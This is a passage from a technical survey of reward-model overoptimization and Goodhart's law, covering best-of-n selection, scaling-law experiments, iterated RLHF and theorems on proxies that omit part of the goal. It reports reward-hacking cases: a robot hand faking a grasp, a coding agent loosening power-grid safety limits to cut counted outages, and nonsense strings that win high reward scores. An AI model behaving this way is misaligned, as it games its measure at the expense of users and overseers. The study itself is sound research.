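Joint normality is a strong condition because it requires the errors to vary equally for good and bad candidates. If the errors are normal but vary more for bad candidates, the highest scores eventually come from bad candidates as the number of candidates grows. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can then be worse than a random pick, and their simulations reached that point within 512 candidates. The proxy had a ranking accuracy of 0.83 in one of the conditions where performance declined.

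Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a decline begins for questions with right and wrong answers. They assume that the scores of right answers follow one normal curve and the scores of wrong answers another. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a larger n first helps and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

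n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the average scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the turn comes at about n = 3,000. Widening the gap between the averages to 1.5 delays it to about 66 million, which is too late to matter for most purposes. Only removing the excess spread among wrong answers eliminates the turn entirely.

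When the error depends on the goal, stricter selection can also drive the expected goal towards minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, because its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Checking the proxy for bias and uneven variance would not reveal this dependence.

In a case studied by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where the error depends on the goal, a lighter error tail even seems to make the result of selection worse. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and errors tend to be larger where the goal is smaller. Over the whole pool, the error follows a power law with exponent b and a smallest value of η. As the threshold m rises, the average goal of the selected candidates falls towards its minimum of zero, roughly as (η/m)^(b − 1). If η is 1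 and the threshold is 100, this gives about 0.0001 for b = 3 but 0.00000001 for b = 5, which has the lighter tail. With a lighter tail, an error of a given size occurs only at a smaller value of the goal.

But a lighter tail also leaves fewer candidates above the threshold. At high thresholds, the fraction above it is itself about (η/m)^(b − 1), so two selectors who keep the same tiny fraction get about the same average goal, however heavy the tail is. The damage in this example comes from the link between low quality and large errors, which remains when the tail is thinner.

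The results need different assumptions:

| Result | Goal | Error | Independent? | Under strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, normal case | Normal | Normal | Yes | Correlation slowly fades |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, power-law case | Bounded | Power law | Yes | Goal rises, then returns to average |
| Kwa and colleagues, failure of the KL penalty | Light-tailed | Heavy enough to give the proxy a heavy tail | Not needed | Proxy can soar while the goal stays put |
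| Kwa and colleagues, success of the KL penalty | Light-tailed, no upper limit | Light-tailed | Yes | Goal rises without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, normal case | Varies more than the error | Jointly normal with the goal | Not needed | Goal rises without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, heavy-tailed case | Exponential | Power law, larger where the goal is small | No | Goal falls to its minimum |

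### Tests of actual reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

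Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one they found was too improbable to be worth exploiting. A model that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. But they could not search every string, and they measured the tail of the scores, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors.

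Later work partly supports their finding. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. They also describe an attack that searches directly over token sequences and finds nonsense text with abnormally high scores. The tail may therefore be heavier under optimization than it appears in ordinary sampling.

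In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, their scores have a fixed maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to it. Their result does not contradict the earlier finding because it concerns a different property.

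The most direct evidence comes from Gui and colleagues, who compared scores with correctness on tasks with checkable answers. They studied 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved the same programming task. In one of them, which used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a success rate about 16 percentage points lower than choosing one at random.

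The shape of the score distribution alone predicted these failures worse than chance. Overall ranking accuracy predicted them about as well as the paper's measure, which uses only top-scoring responses. In this sample, proxies that failed at the top usually ranked poorly overall too, although in theory a proxy can rank well overall and still fail at the top. Better overall ranking accuracy may therefore prevent many such failures in practice, at least when choosing among up to 32 candidates.

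In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the mathematics. They argue that outcomes are benign only under narrow conditions, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit how far they optimize. The theorems show that a high correlation doesn't guarantee a benign outcome, but they don't show that heavy-tailed or goal-dependent errors are usual.

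Developers who have correct answers to check against can sometimes find the breaking point too. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum n for each combination and tested that limit on the other half. In the six bad combinations, this raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. But data with 32 responses per prompt cannot show what would happen with the best of 10,000.

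## Reward models of increasing size: divergence outside familiar data

Having people judge thousands of outputs, each selected as the best of 60,000, would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This was the founding experiment on how far a learned measure can be optimized before it fails. They also varied the measure's quality directly by training the same kind of reward model at many sizes.

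### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues call the stand-in the gold model. It has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and its score counts as the goal G. They generated 100,000 comparisons between two answers to a prompt, always labeling the answer with the higher gold score as "preferred". They trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Each smaller model then served as a proxy M.

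They used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimize the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, called the *policy*, against each proxy. They then measured how the gold score changed.

One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, but their average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls.

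### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in average gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The authors found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory, which would normally be a reason to distrust them beyond the data. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

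In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there, and it quadruples the KL divergence at the peak, which is d². The table uses an invented α of 1.

| β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Candidates needed to get there | Gain at the peak |
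|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.6 nats | 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 25 nats | about 200 billion | 2.5 |

Up to the peak, selection still helps, but the gain falls short. Past the peak, further selection does harm, and at d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak, the whole gain is gone. A proxy with half the β and the same α peaks at exactly that point. So a modest improvement in β can turn an amount of selection that erases the gain into the ideal amount, although the better proxy also fails under enough selection.

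The reinforcement learning curve is even more sensitive to β. Its peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the height of the peak is β times that distance. If α is 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 2.7 to about 20 and raises the gain from about 1.4 to 5. As the paper notes, the formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

### What α and β may stand for

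Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the varieties of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, but faster than αd. Part of the apparent gain is therefore not real even under weak optimization, and they interpret this part as regressional.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the goal fall, so the bend in the curve needs another explanation. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that β mainly reflects extremal Goodhart. The proxy was fitted to ordinary answers from the starting policy, and strong optimization finds answers unlike those. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

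As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy appeared in β. If the paper's interpretation is right, larger proxies did better because they stayed accurate further from familiar answers.

This reading is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a curve that bends downwards, and according to the paper, causal effects would look much like regressional ones in its data. The experiment did not separately measure how unfamiliar the answers were or how the proxy's errors grew with unfamiliarity.

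Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize more, though a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's weak spots sooner. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the experiment does not capture adversarial Goodhart, and they advise caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

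### What more comparisons buy

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether they had reached it through size or data. But they could not find a simple law for the effect of data.

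In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached at any level of selection up to best-of-8,192. This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

Their theoretical model suggests why the growth is so slow. It assumes that the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the expected values of the rest stay at the average. Even a perfect optimizer can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the highest of 2M normal draws lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This ceiling depends on the number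 of different answers compared.

Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. Doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The safe KL divergence grows faster, in proportion to log M. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n, so the number of candidates n can grow roughly in step with M.

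The law held in a test with 300,000 noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as its square root did. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy and did not train one.

### Labelling fresh answers

If optimization moves the policy away from the labelled answers, an obvious remedy is to label some of its new answers. Developers do this in rounds. They optimize the policy for a while, collect preferences on its new answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The retrained reward model's training data then includes kinds of answers that were missing the first time.

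Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one improves the result by βd log k. The second round adds about 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The α term does not change, so fresh labels do not remove the regressional part of the gap. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail for large k, because it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

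Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a much smaller policy, and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted from the original policy. Most methods gained little after the third round.

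The comparison of training sets suggests that both coverage of the new answers and the amount of data matter. Reward models trained only on the latest round's preferences had no more data than the first one, but they still prevented the collapse. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The levelling-off resembles the logarithm in the prediction, but the agreement is looser than it looks, because the formula describes a policy that continues each round from where the last one ended. Such policies were fragile in the experiment. One overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every design. In each round,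 the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set that a model ranks correctly. But optimization changes the policy's answers, so they may no longer resemble those in the test set. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model must be reliable on whatever answers optimization leads to, and predicting existing labels well does not guarantee that.

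In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on preferences between ready-made answers and another on preferences between answers from the policy itself, and measured the difference.

| Training answers | Accuracy on ready-made answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made only | 76% | 59% |
| The policy's own only | 63% | 66% |

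Reward models that were accurate on ready-made answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The first model fits this description, yet it would score much higher on a test of ready-made answers.

Accuracy can mislead even on familiar answers, because it ignores how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to write, reinforcement learning has almost no signal to follow, even if the model ranks the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

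To test this, they compressed their gold model's scores without changing their order. The resulting model was 100 per cent accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than proxies that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy did better than the gold model. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

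A reward model that makes training slow is a different problem from Goodhart's law, because the proxy and the goal both rise slowly and need not diverge. Razin and colleagues still regard accuracy as protection against reward hacking. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Their result on slow training shows that accuracy poorly predicts what a fixed amount of training will achieve.

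In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to predict training results. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the improvement in the gold score. One reason is that errors differ in their effects. Underrating a poor answer does little damage, since training would make that answer rarer anyway. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1 but is rare, a common answer deserves 0.8, and everything else deserves −1. Accurate scores first move the policy towards the common answer, where it can stall for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the common answer −1 moves the policy straight to the best one. An adjusted accuracy measure that doesn't penalize some harmless errors usually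 predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with the smaller model kept improving, while the policy trained with the larger one collapsed, although its reward rose steadily throughout.

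The two models differed in how often they were right for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, 59 per cent of the larger model's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40 per cent for the smaller model. A bad reason can give the right verdict on ordinary answers but fail once a policy learns to produce bullet points for their own sake. This is extremal Goodhart again, and inspecting the reasons gave some warning of it.

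Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the trained policies' performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that required both the right verdict and the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from the one collapse, since accuracy correlated with performance at roughly 0.65 to 0.8 among the other six reward models, going by the paper's results. Accuracy was a fair guide to ordinary differences between these models, but it did not predict the collapse. The check on reasons also has a weakness, because another AI model wrote most of the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them.

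Larger reward models are not always better at recognising flawed answers, either. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs, each with a good answer and one that has a specific flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. On the test portion, a 20-billion-parameter reward model preferred the good answer 79.9 per cent of the time. Two smaller models from another family preferred it 82.8 per cent of the time at 3 billion parameters and 84.1 per cent at 8 billion.

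This does not contradict the smooth trend that Gao and colleagues found, because they varied size while keeping architecture and training data the same, and these families differ in both. The 20-billion-parameter model did beat the 1.8-billion-parameter model in the same family, which scored 70.0 per cent, but the improvement was uneven, and the larger model did worse on two of the three kinds of false authority. Like other accuracy tests, the benchmark uses fixed pairs and trains no policy, so it shows which known tricks fool a reward model but not which others a policy might find during training.

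### The gold model's own errors

In the experiments with a gold model, the goal is itself a proxy. The full discrepancy between a reward model and what people want has two parts:

M − G = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − what people want).

A larger reward model, more comparisons and fresh labels all reduce the first part. They do not reduce the second, because the gold model supplies the labels, and a proxy that matched it perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes. Random mistakes in the labels may average out, as the noisy-label test suggests, but systematic ones do not.

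The experiments may also understate the problem if the proxy and the gold model make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility, and their proxies had the same architecture as their gold model. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score keeps rising while the answers get worse, so the fitted curve doesn't show the decline.

Human judges can make systematic mistakes too. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball without doing so. The judges had rewarded the appearance of a grasp, so a reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have rewarded it as well.

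## Objectives that omit part of the goal: two theorems

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out part of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, isolate this problem by modeling a proxy that measures some parts of the goal without error and omits the rest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the goal a proxy must contain for a very capable optimizer to pursue it safely.

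### Taking from what the proxy does not count

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes, such as the quality and diversity of the posts a website recommends. People want more of every attribute, but the attributes share limited resources, so eventually one can rise only if another falls. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. An optimizer changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

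The smallest case has two attributes, x and y, which share 2 units of a resource. Let the goal be √x + √y and the proxy √x.

| x | y | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the optimizer starts from an even split, the goal falls from 2 to about 1.41. Measuring x more precisely would not change this, because the proxy already measures x perfectly. A cruder gauge might even do less damage. If the gauge could not distinguish 1.9 from 2 and the optimizer stopped at 1.9, the goal would fall only to 1.69.

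The gap between measure and goal, M − G, is −1 at the even split and 0 at the end, when there is none of the y that the proxy omits. The gap closes while G falls, so anyone who watched only its size would think the proxy was improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute, and raise the proxy further.

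This need not be a disaster. In the small case y cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or as bad as one cares to name. (Formally, the feasible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

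Suppose the goal is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), again with 2 units to share between x and y. An even split gives −0.74. Maximizing x gives −1.14 if y can fall no lower than 0, and −148 if y can fall to −5.

The first condition fails if one attribute can always make up for another. If the goal were x + y, moving a unit from y to x would leave the total unchanged, so optimizing x would do no harm however low y fell. The condition holds, roughly, when each attribute adds less value, or becomes harder to increase, the more of it there already is.

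In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a website's goal is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The website's designers count only revenue and engagement quality in their proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As they optimize the proxy, the goal first rises, then levels off and falls, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counts. If no attribute can be negative, the best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20, while fully optimizing the proxy gives the two counted attributes about 7.1 each and the others 0, for a total of 14.1.

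### Freezing the omitted attributes or changing the proxy

One repair is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the goal, provided the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. But this can rule out useful trades. In the small case, freezing y at 1.8 keeps x at 0.2. The optimizer would also need a way to avoid disturbing a large and partly unknown set of attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

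Another repair is to keep changing the proxy. At x = 0.2 and y = 1.8, a little more x is worth three times as much as the same amount of y, so it makes sense for the proxy to count x. At x = 1 the two are worth the same, and a person who stops the optimizer there gets the maximum value of 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves the goal if the proxy always counts the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, the optimizer wastes nothing, and it changes little between checks. Without the no-waste assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the optimizer off immediately.

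Combining the two repairs eventually reaches the best possible state, even if the proxy counts only two attributes at a time. But the person must still know how much every attribute currently matters, including the ones that were too hard to measure.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that people who write contracts face the same difficulty. Nobody can list every contingency, so the parties sometimes sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate as they learn more.

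### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues consider a designer who must choose an objective before the agent learns about its environment. The objective scores outcomes and ignores how they came about. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected score.

They judge the result against two reference points. The first is an *uninformed policy*, which uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective, such as a high score from an untrained network that rates camera images. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable to get that score, so its competence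 makes it far more dangerous than the fallen robot.

The *safety threshold* is a level of true reward between these two reference points, and Marklund and colleagues call anything below it catastrophic. If the threshold is as high as the best uninformed policy's value, even an agent that does slightly worse than that policy counts as catastrophic.

The last ingredient is *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent trying to produce a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. Let t be the threshold, a the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and b a baseline equal to the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. To keep the agent's expected true reward at or above t, the proxy must carry at least

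(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in square brackets is a KL divergence between two biased coins, one with probability t of heads and the other with probability b.

With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.3 bits. If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

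A toy case in the paper explains the multiplication. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, and outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be reachable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the reachable group, so for a 50% chance of safety, the proxy must give a safe outcome the highest score in about half of the groups. This takes about 2.3 bits of information per group on average, and nearly all of that information concerns outcomes the agent can never reach.

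The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so collecting this much information from such choices alone would take at least 2.3 million of them, nearly eight times as many as in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues. But the bound counts information from any source, including what existing text reveals about what people want.

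Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, and that describing just one might take terabytes. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which makes a serious blackout more likely. The designer could patch this flaw after noticing it, but could not list every such flaw in advance.

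The formula gives terabytes per group only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The baseline enters only through a logarithm, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bracket from 2.3 bits to only 5.6. For the formula to give one terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. This is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of what happens on the grid, but the paper doesn't estimate how rare safe outcomes are.

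### Holding the optimizer back

A proxy with far less information can still help a weaker optimizer, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best uninformed policies and shift probability towards those that the proxy scores highly, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting point. They prove that for any limit on the proxy's information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and an amount of optimization pressure that together produce a better result than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

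The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down version of the true reward plus random noise. Because the noise favours no policy on average, the proxy still tends to score better policies higher, so the first small increase in optimisation pressure raises the true value.

The improvement may be tiny. Suppose an optimizer can choose between two policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and a proxy picks the better one 55 per cent of the time. The expected value rises from 0.50 with a random choice to 0.51. The proxy carries only about 0.007 bits of information about which policy is better, so a much larger gain would be surprising.

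The theorem also does not cover proxies with systematic errors, which can favour worse policies from the first step, and it does not show where to stop optimizing. If Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can find that point in advance, a developer could know that a useful level of optimization exists and still overshoot it. Gao and colleagues found the peaks of their reward-model curves by taking measurements beyond them.

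### Testing the assumptions

The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday, and a reward model is useful only because it can generalise in this way. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

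They argue that this makes little difference if the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are equally attainable, so that a cell's members are either all reachable or all out of reach. The conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome is reachable with a chance of one in a million, independently of the others in its cell:

| Outcomes in each cell | Attainability of a cell | Bits needed, at least |
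|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | about 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.63 | about 3.7 |

So if people's preferences concern broad categories, such as whether the lights stay on, and an agent can nearly always reach some member of each category, the bound almost disappears. The truth presumably lies between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

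The bound is also weak if even one outcome is nearly always attainable. Many systems can shut themselves down in almost any environment. If that counts as a single outcome or cell, a is close to 1 and the bound is about 2.3 bits. A bound this low doesn't rule out a safe objective that needs little information, but it doesn't show that a useful one exists, since the safe objective might be a useless one that rewards only shutting down.

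The proof also requires the true reward to be independent of what is attainable. This condition may fail if people have come to want things partly because they can get them.

The theorem assumes an agent that optimizes perfectly. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why trained models do not, even when the objective is exactly right: a model can represent only some behaviours, it learns from limited data, and training stops before finding the best solution. Marklund and colleagues accept that a model whose training has ended may not pursue its training objective at all, and list the safety of such models as an open question. The theorem also leaves out objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person. Marklund and colleagues expect developers to want outcome-based objectives anyway, because these can reward a system for curing cancer even when nobody knows how.

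### Small errors that are safe and small errors that are not

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not discuss this theorem, but its general point that an incomplete objective is not necessarily unsafe limits how far the theorem can be taken. If the proxy and the goal differ by at most ε for every available policy, then the policy that maximizes the proxy scores at most 2ε below the best policy on the goal, because the proxy can overrate the policy it selects by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. With a maximum error of 0.05, the loss cannot exceed 0.1, however strong the optimizer.

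This guarantee needs a limit on the error for every policy the optimizer could choose. A small error on tested examples is not enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with rewards that give some credit for a means as well as for an end. In their example, which Van Roy explains in his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), an agent can reach a prize only by passing through an unpleasant state, and after collecting the prize it must wait a long time before trying again.

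Suppose the prize gives a reward of 100, the unpleasant state gives −1 per step, and a full round takes 1,000 steps. Going for the prize earns about 0.1 per step. Now let the proxy mistakenly give the unpleasant state a reward of 5 because it leads to the prize. Under the proxy, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while going for the prize still earns about 0.1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

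The mistake affects one step in a thousand on a typical round and barely changes the average score, but it affects every step under the policy of staying put. Van Roy describes a similar problem in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's comparisons of short clips got stuck at the top of the ladder.

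### Learning preferences during operation

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent should keep learning what the designer wants while it works. The designer can comment on the agent's actions, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up further evidence of the designer's wishes from its surroundings. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A more careful genie would have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" before granting the wish.

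In the toy case, most of the 2.3 million bits cover groups of outcomes that turn out to be unreachable. If the designer could wait until the agent knew which group was reachable, the lower bound would drop to the 2.3 bits needed for that group. This reduction follows only from the toy case. Marklund and colleagues prove nothing about continual updating and leave open the question of when it would prevent a catastrophe.

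The method also requires the agent to notice when an outcome is doubtful and ask the designer before doing anything irreversible. If the designer does not know that an attribute matters, they may give the wrong answer, or the agent may never ask them the right question.

### What greater accuracy would have to cover

More precise measurement of what a proxy counts does not protect what it omits. This holds even if accuracy is defined as information in Marklund and colleagues' sense. Recording x to a thousand decimal places can add much information about the true reward, but the optimizer still takes everything from y. Their bound is a minimum amount of information, and a proxy can exceed it with information about the wrong things.

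Extra coverage does help, but how much it helps depends on how far the remaining attributes can fall. Suppose four attributes share 4 units of a resource. The table shows the goal after full optimization for the two kinds of utility used above:

| Attributes counted | Square-root utility, floor at 0 | Exponential utility, floor at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −445 |
| 2 | 2.83 | −297 |
| 3 | 3.46 | −149 |
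| 4 | 4.00 | −1.5 |

With square roots, counting three attributes recovers most of what is possible. With exponentials, each added attribute prevents a large loss, but leaving out even one is still disastrous.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, obtain a milder version of the result by assuming that training has partly taught the agent the true goal. The agent then puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation omits, but does not necessarily abandon it. In the two-attribute case, an optimizer that weighted the proxy and the true goal equally would settle at x = 1.6 and y = 0.4. The true goal's value would be 1.90, compared with 1.41 for an optimizer that maximized only the proxy. The loss is also smaller if effort on an evaluated attribute improves an omitted one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

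Wang and Huang also estimate how much more evaluation an AI agent needs as it gains software tools. Evaluators must check how it uses each tool and how it combines them. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. If a team's budget covers exactly 55 checks for 10 tools and grows in proportion to the number of tools, it will cover 550 of the 5,050 checks for 100 tools, or 11 per cent. They predict that giving the same model more tools will lower the quality of whatever its evaluation omits, but they have not tested this.

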